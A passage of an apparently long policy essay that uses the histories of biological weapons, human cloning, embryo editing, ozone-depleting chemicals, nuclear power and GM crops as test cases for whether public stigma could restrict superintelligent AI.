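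His decision about toxins a few months later is harder to explain by usefulness alone. Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as the one that causes botulism, and his announcement had left their status unclear. The official advice was to keep the option of using toxins that chemists made in a laboratory. Meselson argued against this in *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper that the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates to January 1970. In it he borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial asking how the president could renounce typhoid and then embrace botulism. By Meselson's account, Kissinger told a colleague that this line changed Nixon's mind, and Nixon gave up all toxins. Fear of looking ridiculous is at least related to stigma. But the story is second-hand, and Nixon gave up little, since the Joint Chiefs considered only one of the toxins worth further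 research.

There is some evidence that germ weapons were more useful than the review suggested. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, which reviews Ed Regis's history of the American programme, says that Nixon ended it just when 25 years of work "had finally reached fruition". But even if the weapons worked, the armed services had reasons not to want them. According to Meselson, the Air Force disliked germs because it could not calculate how many planes it would need to kill a given number of people. The Navy wanted to keep its ships clean, and the Army worried about infecting its own soldiers.

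Meselson added that the Army thought the weapons dishonourable. This makes it harder to treat revulsion and low usefulness as rival explanations, because officers who are ashamed of a weapon will not plan or train for it, which makes it less useful.

### The chemical weapons taboo

The political scientist Richard Price has made a similar argument about gas. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald reject the common view that countries stopped using gas because it worked poorly, since armies often rated it highly. In the Second World War, an American general thought gas was the most promising weapon against Japanese soldiers in caves, and Japan could not have responded in kind, but the United States never used it. Historians say gas went unused in that war partly because armies feared retaliation and partly because they were unprepared for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald reply that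 the stigma and the legal bans help explain why the armies were unprepared.

Luck played a surprisingly large part in creating the taboo against gas weapons. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) traces it to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where delegates banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such shells yet, so none had to give anything up. In 1915 the Germans released chlorine from cylinders, which the wording did not cover, and soon both sides were using gas on a huge scale. Afterwards, some veterans remembered gas with horror, but in 1926 the American Legion declared it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

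The chemical industry then helped bring about the ban. Its lobbyists wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what chemical weapons would soon be able to do, which frightened the public into demanding a prohibition. At the 1921–22 Washington conference, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state pushed through a ban on using it first. Delegates agreed partly because they thought they were only repeating old rules. That treaty never came into force, but the Geneva Protocol took over its clause on gas. This history fits Finnemore and Sikkink's order of events better than Tegmark's, because the 1899 law came before most of the revulsion and gave people a reason to treat gas as a special case.

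Miller wrote in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) that after the horrors of the First World War it was "fairly easy to develop international bans on chemical weapons". He is right only about bans on use. Governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol within seven years of the war, but Italy, which had ratified it, used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The superpowers also built up large stocks. Even if the public condemned gas in 1918, governments did not agree to ban possession and destroy their stocks until 75 years later, when they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. By then the Cold War was over, and the convention, which took effect in 1997, included compulsory inspections.

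### A convention without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty that would prohibit making or possessing germ weapons as well as using them. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in 1971. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012) quotes Nixon's hope that biology would now be devoted "not to destruction but to the service of mankind".

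The convention has no routine inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could veto an investigation. This must have seemed a small risk to American officials, since the United States was destroying its own stocks anyway. The National Security Council's staff had written in 1969 that no nation was known to consider germ weapons important to its security.

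The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. The decision came from the top of the Communist Party and the armed forces, according to *CSWMD Occasional Paper 11*, from the US National Defense University. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* dates Biopreparat, the agency in charge, to 1973, a year after the Soviet signature. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, and some of its germs were meant for long-range missiles. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and a supposedly civilian drug company.

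In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years Meselson found their explanation plausible. He later led the investigation that traced the deaths to the plant. Other countries learned the full size of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

This is a problem for Miller's view that people will report colleagues who do forbidden work once most of society thinks it evil. Thousands of Soviet scientists and technicians knew at least part of the secret, yet it was kept for about sixteen years. Informers in the Soviet Union had good reason to be afraid, but many insiders may also have believed that they were only keeping up with the Americans. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a Soviet belief that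 the Americans had never really stopped their own program.

The CIA gave that belief some support by ignoring Nixon's order and keeping a small stock that included 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate committee revealed this in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme, but they cannot have started it, because Biopreparat was already two years old. Soviet leaders also knew that some of the charges against the United States were false because they had invented them. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg dates the Soviet campaign of fabricated accusations to 1949 in his 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

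The Soviet leaders went to great trouble to hide their biological weapons programme and never defended it openly, which shows that stigma affected them. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted it had existed. Three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, so nobody abroad could be sure all the work had ended.

Diplomats spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. The Bush administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, and it wanted to protect trade secrets and its own biodefence research. The first objection has some force, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The biodefence research carried dangers too. That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five Americans, and the FBI eventually blamed a biodefence scientist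 at Fort Detrick.

### What biologists paused in the 1970s

Tegmark told The World that scientists and the public turned against human cloning after much discussion "in the '70s", while Miller dates the stigma to the 1990s. Both are partly right. In 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, warned in *The Atlantic* that human cloning was coming and that the public should debate it soon. In 1978 a journalist published a book about a millionaire who had supposedly had himself cloned. The story was a hoax, but Congress held a hearing. Many people found human cloning repellent, but biologists had cloned only frogs and other simple animals, so governments had no urgent reason to ban it.

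In the 1970s, scientists paused research on recombinant DNA, not human cloning. Biologists had learned to splice a gene from one organism into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies. They call this cloning too, which may be why people confuse the two. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They feared that such bacteria might escape and make people ill.

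About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. Some experiments could be done in an ordinary laboratory, while others required sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to put off a few of the riskiest experiments. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for anyone it funded.

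The public had been largely absent from Asilomar but soon became involved. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then allowed them under a local safety law. Members of Congress proposed national laws, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. As time passed without the feared accidents, the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules, and gene splicing became the basis of a large industry. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for a short pause that researchers chose themselves, mostly for reasons other than disgust, and that did not lead to a ban on the technology.

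### Dolly and the laws that followed

Most laws against human cloning date from after February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to hold off as well. In January 1998, European governments began signing a treaty that bans human cloning, and Britain and Japan passed their own laws soon afterwards. Germany had already banned human cloning in 1990, before it was technically possible.

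Gallup found in 2001 that 88% of Americans thought human cloning morally wrong. People also objected on practical grounds, because the Scottish team that cloned Dolly the sheep had needed 277 attempts to get one lamb. In 1997 Clinton's bioethics commission based its call for a ban mainly on the danger to the child.

Even so, the United States has never passed a federal law against human cloning. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not. Nearly every member of Congress opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether scientists could clone embryos for medical research and destroy them after a few days. Opponents of abortion wanted the law to ban this research, its supporters wanted the law to allow it, and neither side would vote for the other's version. Some states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration says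 that anyone who wants to clone a human must first get its permission.

The same disagreement prevented a United Nations treaty. France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on cloning babies in 2001, but the United States and others insisted on banning research cloning too. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, calling on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China were among the countries that voted against it.

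Congress did not pass a bill on cloning despite 88% agreement on the central question. Tegmark's coalition could run into the same trouble once legislators have to decide exactly what a prohibition covers.

### A product with few customers

There is no obvious way to make much money from human cloning, although Tegmark asked his interviewer to imagine how much a million clones could make. A clone begins as a baby, takes about twenty years to grow up and belongs to nobody. Infertile couples already have test-tube fertilisation and donated eggs or sperm, which are safer than cloning and far more likely to work. Scientists who wanted to clone embryos for medical research also found a substitute in 2006 and 2007, when Japanese researchers learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic cells.

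The technique is also still dangerous. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got only two live births, despite using cells from a fetus, which are easier to clone than an adult's. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages, and some of the children born might be very sick.

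A few people did want to clone humans. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect said it had produced a cloned girl, but it never offered proof. Stigma and law probably discouraged more serious scientists, who would have lost their careers. But the case is weak evidence on whether stigma can stop something that many customers want and investors will fund, because demand for cloning may be low anyway. Dog owners face much weaker disapproval and can pay a company about $50,000 to clone their pet, yet that has remained a small business.

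### From cloning to embryo editing

Editing an embryo's genes is a better test, because more parents might want it. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it fairly easy in the 2010s. Scientists at an international meeting in 2015 agreed that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly accepted it. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to try to protect them from HIV.

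Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. Yet several American scientists had known about his plans and not reported him publicly, although some had told him they disapproved. The norm failed to stop the first violation, but the punishment probably discouraged imitators. When a Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019, his own government opposed them.

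In May 2025 three scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. But that autumn a company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can safely prevent inherited disease. The *Wall Street Journal* named Sam Altman of OpenAI among the company's backers. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Since 2015 Congress has used its annual budget bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The companies can still do laboratory research, and they could look for a country with looser rules.

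Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The larger market for editing would be parents who want taller, cleverer or longer-lived children. If editing became safe enough to sell to them, the stigma would for the first time face the kind of demand Tegmark imagines for cloning.

### The four questions

| Question | Biological weapons | Human cloning |
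|---|---|---|
| Did disapproval come before the decision? | Yes, though most of it concerned chemical weapons | Yes, by more than twenty years in some circles |
| What other causes were present? | Low military value, nuclear weapons as a substitute, fear of cheap weapons spreading | Danger to mother and child, little demand, other fertility treatments |
| Did the rule bind the leading actors? | The United States largely complied; the Soviet Union signed and cheated | Many countries have bans; the United States has no federal one |
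| Did it end the activity, or move it? | It ended the American arsenal, while Soviet work grew in secret | Nobody has proved the birth of a clone; investors have turned to embryo editing |

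## Ozone-depleting chemicals

Few people wanted germ weapons or human clones, but in the early 1970s nearly every household in a rich country used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were in refrigerators, car air conditioners and hair sprays. When Americans learned that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, many stopped buying sprays that contained them. Manufacturers changed their formulas, and the federal government then banned CFCs in sprays. Restricting CFCs in refrigerators and foam took another decade and a treaty. By then, the largest producer of CFCs expected to earn more from their replacements.

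### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that react with almost nothing at ground level. That makes them safe in a kitchen, but it also lets them survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

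- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, that oxygen atom passes to a free oxygen atom and the chlorine can react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, icy clouds make the damage much worse. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that winds circling the continent trap the very cold air in which these clouds form.

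### The aerosol boycott

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in *Nature* in June 1974. Few people outside their field noticed until September, when the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A month later, a character in *All in the Family*, then the most popular comedy on American television, scolded his wife about her hair spray. In November, the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) mentioned a Harvard prediction that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years if people kept using CFCs at the same rate.

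Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC use. DuPont, the largest producer, warned that restrictions would hurt an industry that employed 200,000 Americans, but its own customers soon began to abandon CFCs. By its own account, SC Johnson, the maker of Johnson Wax, announced on 17 June 1975 that it had removed CFCs from its production lines "effective today". It could do this overnight because it had other propellants available. The company also planned a label saying that its cans contained no CFCs "claimed to harm the ozone layer". This wording gave worried consumers a reason to buy its products without committing the company to the theory. Other large consumer brands followed.

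The federal government was slower. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) voted three to two to reject the environmentalists' petition, though it later granted it. In October 1976, a month after the National Academy of Sciences had broadly confirmed the theory, two other agencies proposed to phase out CFC sprays. From October 1977, new sprays containing food, drugs or cosmetics had to carry a warning about ozone. CPSC said the labels should encourage people to cut back voluntarily until the ban took effect, so the government was now spreading the disapproval itself. The final order, issued in March 1978, stopped companies from making CFCs for most sprays that October and from filling cans with them that December, with exemptions for products such as some medical inhalers.

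EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that the CFCs released from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before the ban began. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American consumers cut their demand for sprays by more than half, a larger drop than the official figures suggest. Disapproval may not explain the whole decline, because the country was in recession until the spring of 1975 and manufacturers could see from late 1976 that a rule was coming. But Johnson Wax acted while the federal government was still refusing to, and no other case so far follows Tegmark's order of events so closely.

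### Why refrigerators escaped

Giving up CFC sprays required almost no sacrifice. Manufacturers could use butane or propane, which are flammable but cheaper than CFCs, or fit a hand pump, and consumers could switch to stick deodorant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told consumers in 1978 that they might not notice any difference. Some campaigners against superintelligence hope that narrower AI tools could make a prohibition on it similarly painless.

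People who disapproved of CFCs could not avoid them when buying a refrigerator. Every new refrigerator contained them, sealed out of sight, and older refrigerants such as ammonia were poisonous. DuPont's chemists had found several possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" while customers could still buy CFCs.

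The public also stopped paying attention once the sprays had gone. In 1980 the EPA proposed restricting the other uses of CFCs, but President Reagan's new administration had little sympathy for this. Then the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding its search for replacements. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study based partly on interviews at DuPont, found that by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of American sprays.

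The boycott still delayed growth in CFC production. *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* shows that world production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. It might have fallen further if disapproval had spread abroad, but most European governments rejected the American approach and their companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. In Britain, a campaign against spray cans had little success until 1988, after governments had signed a treaty.

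### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 about twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. Researchers had expected only a small, gradual loss. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned that delay could lead to an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump".

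When negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists did not yet know whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole, and the negotiators had formally left it out of their discussions. Soon afterwards, measurements from research aircraft over Antarctica provided strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. This made CFCs a bad long-term choice for anyone designing a refrigerator or a factory, since supplies would shrink on a known schedule. It also gave chemical companies a reason to invest in substitutes that nobody would have bought while CFCs remained cheap and plentiful.

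A country that stayed out of the protocol could still have made CFCs for everyone else. The protocol therefore forbade members to buy CFCs from non-members, and later to sell CFCs to them or import their refrigerators and air conditioners. Each new member made staying out less attractive, because it left non-members with fewer countries to trade with. The treaty also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to worry about cutting CFCs almost alone. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits the combination of trade restrictions and a ratification threshold with making membership attractive to nearly every country once enough others had joined.

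Poorer countries had ten extra years to meet the targets, but many still objected. Industrial countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and India and China did not see why they should pay for expensive replacements to solve a problem they had hardly caused. Their own consumption was growing fast enough to undo the treaty's cuts. At a meeting in London in June 1990, richer governments agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, starting with $160 million for three years and rising to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did. Poorer countries would now receive money and equipment if they complied and lose trade if they refused. At the same meeting, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

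This mix of payment and pressure also worked on Russia, which had already broken the rules. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not meet its deadline. They limited its exports of CFCs and made further aid depend on progress, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. The members assumed, probably rightly, that a bankrupt chemical industry needed help to comply, and nobody treated Russia as a pariah.

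### DuPont changes its position

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity for making CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat to health or the environment, then spent a decade saying the research did not show this. In the summer of 1986 two of its scientists found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced it would support an international limit on CFCs.

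Supporting a limit also made commercial sense for DuPont. The boycott and the aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. The substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of their products. If a $600 refrigerator held $1 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9, or 1.5%. But no customer would pay more while a rival could go on using CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It wanted an international rule because one that applied only to the United States would again have favoured its European competitors.

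DuPont did not yet want a complete ban. In February 1988 three senators challenged it to keep its promise from the 1970s, and on 4 March Heckert refused. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes his reply that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. Nine days later the company said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Heckert called the report "important new information", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

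The dates do not fit the idea that shame changed DuPont's mind. The senators had tried to embarrass the company, and Heckert turned them down. Maxwell and Briscoe think the important decision came in 1986 and that the panel's report only sped things up. Smith (1998) says DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a binding agreement and then for deeper cuts, but Heckert's letter shows that it was still resisting deep cuts in early March 1988. Reputation did influence the timing of the announcement, because DuPont's vice-president for external affairs feared that another producer would withdraw first and wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit.

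### Why governments agreed

The political scientist Peter Haas gave scientists much of the credit in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He described an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agreed about the problem's cause and what to do about it. Some worked inside the EPA and the United Nations Environment Programme, where they could turn their views into policy. His account fits the years after the treaty well. DuPont reversed its position days after a report by a panel that included one of its own scientists, and governments tightened the rules as the evidence grew. His account fits the 1987 treaty itself less well, because governments signed it while experts still disagreed about the ozone hole. European governments had also read the same research as the Americans for a decade and drawn different conclusions.

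Sunstein and Barrett put more weight on American self-interest. Both cite an EPA estimate of the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits to the United States, where the benefits came mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths.

| Who carries out the cuts | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All members of the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

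These figures, in 1985 dollars, cover many decades and depend on uncertain forecasts. But even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained by acting alone. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Martin says the leading AI companies are in one. This supports the claim by the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines that governments join such treaties out of self-interest. Still, some officials in Washington were not persuaded. In 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty. The ridicule that followed weakened the treaty's opponents within the administration.

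Others emphasise business interests. Maxwell and Briscoe write of a coalition of "the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists wanted CFCs gone and DuPont wanted to sell the replacements. The profit motive alone does not explain much, because DuPont had known about possible replacements since the 1970s and did nothing with them until new rules seemed likely. The profits were also less certain than DuPont hoped. Congress taxed the company's windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics firms, which had been among DuPont's most profitable customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water or not to clean them at all. Falkner (2005) argues that industries that used CFCs rather than making them became more important once governments had to carry out the phase-out.

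Consumer disapproval was probably enough to end CFC sprays in the United States. It had much less to do with the treaty, because most people had forgotten about CFCs by 1985, until a frightening discovery reminded them. But by destroying the market for sprays, the boycott made CFCs a poor business, so DuPont had less to lose when it later decided to give them up. The campaigners of 1975 are unlikely to have planned this effect.

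### Illegal foam and a slow recovery

The world produced 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985. Industrial countries had almost entirely stopped making them by 1996, and the rest had by 2010. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, members have now phased out 99.5% of all ozone-depleting substances.

The most serious known violation came to light in 2018. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese manufacturers who admitted using it in insulation. They said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the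 increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The Chinese government doubted the scale of the problem but inspected thousands of businesses, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. Global emissions of CFC-11 fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The foam makers do not seem to have felt much stigma, since they told strangers what they were doing. The cheating ended because the emissions could be detected from other countries and the Chinese government did not want to be responsible for them.

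Detection depended partly on luck, because the South Korean and Japanese stations were downwind. Large parts of the world have no such stations. In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Kigali and agreed to give the fund for poorer countries $695 million over the next three years, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions would produce.

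CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reported that since about 2000, ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of unusual winds, but NOAA and NASA scientists still consider the recovery on track. The next full UN assessment is due at the end of 2026.

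Part of the remaining problem is that the protocol allows factories to use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals used this way escape. At that rate, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

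### The four questions

Disapproval clearly came before the American ban on CFC sprays. Before the Montreal Protocol, people were mostly afraid of the ozone hole, and few blamed anyone in particular. Even in the 1970s, shoppers rejected spray deodorants but hardly thought about the chemists who had invented the propellant. DuPont did not report losing staff over CFCs, and officials and environmentalists praised the company when it gave them up. The case therefore offers little support for Miller's plan to make outcasts of the people who build a technology. It does support stigmatizing a product when customers can easily buy something else.

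Other causes were much stronger in 1987 than in 1975. Sprays had cheap replacements from the start, whereas the treaty needed a health scare, benefits that outweighed its costs, and chemical companies that expected to profit.

The rule bound the leading actors, including the United States, the European producers and eventually China and Russia. This was easier because fewer than six companies dominated the industry. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

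CFC production ended, apart from some cheating, and smugglers brought illegal CFCs into American ports in the 1990s. But the first substitutes, HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though less, and governments had to phase them out too. The HFCs that replaced many of them do not damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce those as well. Each time, governments already had a treaty, a fund and an industry used to changing its products, so they did not have to wait for public anger.

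## Campaigns with mixed results: nuclear power, modified crops, landmines, nuclear arsenals and autonomous weapons

Campaigners choose their precedents mostly from technologies that governments restricted. This creates selection bias, and a hypothetical example shows how large it can be.

Suppose campaigners tried to stigmatise 40 technologies and governments then restricted eight of them. Years later, someone looking for precedents finds seven of the eight successes, because people commemorate treaties and historians study them, but only three of the 32 failures.

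| Invented example | Restricted | Not restricted | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 campaigns | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| The 10 that people remember | 7 | 3 | 70% |

Even 20% may overstate the effect of stigma, because governments also restrict some technologies that nobody has campaigned against. If they restrict 15% of those, stigma raises the chance of restriction by only five percentage points.

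Nobody has a complete list of stigma campaigns, but several well-known ones failed or only partly succeeded, and these involved large profits or weapons that armies still wanted.

### Nuclear power in the United States

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the group's case study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

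Americans began protesting against nuclear power almost as soon as companies began selling it. In the early 1960s, local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Their movement spread across the country but never persuaded Congress to ban nuclear power. Instead, regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while plants were still being built. Heninger reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

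The American market for new reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the next four years, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. These dates do not support the common view that the accident caused the industry's decline. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online essay about how the public would react to an AI disaster, takes that view, saying that activists had warned of a meltdown for years and that the accident let them regulate new plants out of existence.

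Protest was not the only reason. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would take ten years to build. Heninger doesn't know why the rules became so strict. Activists may have pushed for them to make nuclear power unaffordable, or regulators may have had no reason to care whether anyone built new plants.

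The accident did give opponents a new way to fight nuclear plants. The federal government then began requiring an evacuation plan for the area around each plant, and local officials could refuse to take part. On Long Island, the county and New York State refused to help with a plan for the Shoreham plant. The owner, which had spent almost $6 billion on the plant, agreed in 1989 to close it before it had sold any power commercially.

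Heninger compares nuclear power with coal to estimate what Americans lost. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, Americans would save $16 billion a year. They would also avoid up to 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. But he assumes that American companies could build reactors far more cheaply than they do now. He also found almost no direct saving if nuclear power replaced natural gas.

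### What accidents add

Opposition to nuclear power succeeded in Austria without the help of an accident. In November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch on a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it has never operated.

The same accidents had very different effects elsewhere. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. France kept building plants and now gets about 70% of its electricity from them. Its government had adopted a huge nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate, and French protesters, though numerous, had much less influence on the decision.

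German companies had started no new reactors since 1982, four years before Chernobyl, and the Green Party had grown partly out of protests against a plant at Wyhl. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel nevertheless extended the lives of the existing reactors. A few months later an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Germans protested in large numbers, and Merkel decided to close all the country's reactors by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023. Heninger cites a study that found that closing the first half of the reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

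Fukushima clearly changed Merkel's mind, but it did not change French policy. An accident seems to matter most where an existing movement can explain what went wrong and demand a particular response. For AI, this suggests that campaigners might gain from building disapproval before a disaster, even if that disapproval achieves little at the time.

The stigma on nuclear power has weakened as electricity has become more valuable. Gallup found that 44% of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2016 and 61% in 2025. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner plans to restart. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that technology companies are working with start-ups to develop and finance new reactors. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the government is using competition with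 China over AI as a pretext for relaxing nuclear safety rules. If so, the AI race that Tegmark wants to stigmatise is helping to weaken the stigma on nuclear power.

### Modified crops in Europe

Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops although no one had shown that GM food made anyone ill. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a tomato paste labelled as GM, which was cheap and sold well. That March, after ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. In the autumn, GM soya arrived from the United States mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers had no way to avoid it. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food". By 1999 the big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients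 from their own brands, and the tomato paste disappeared from sale as well.

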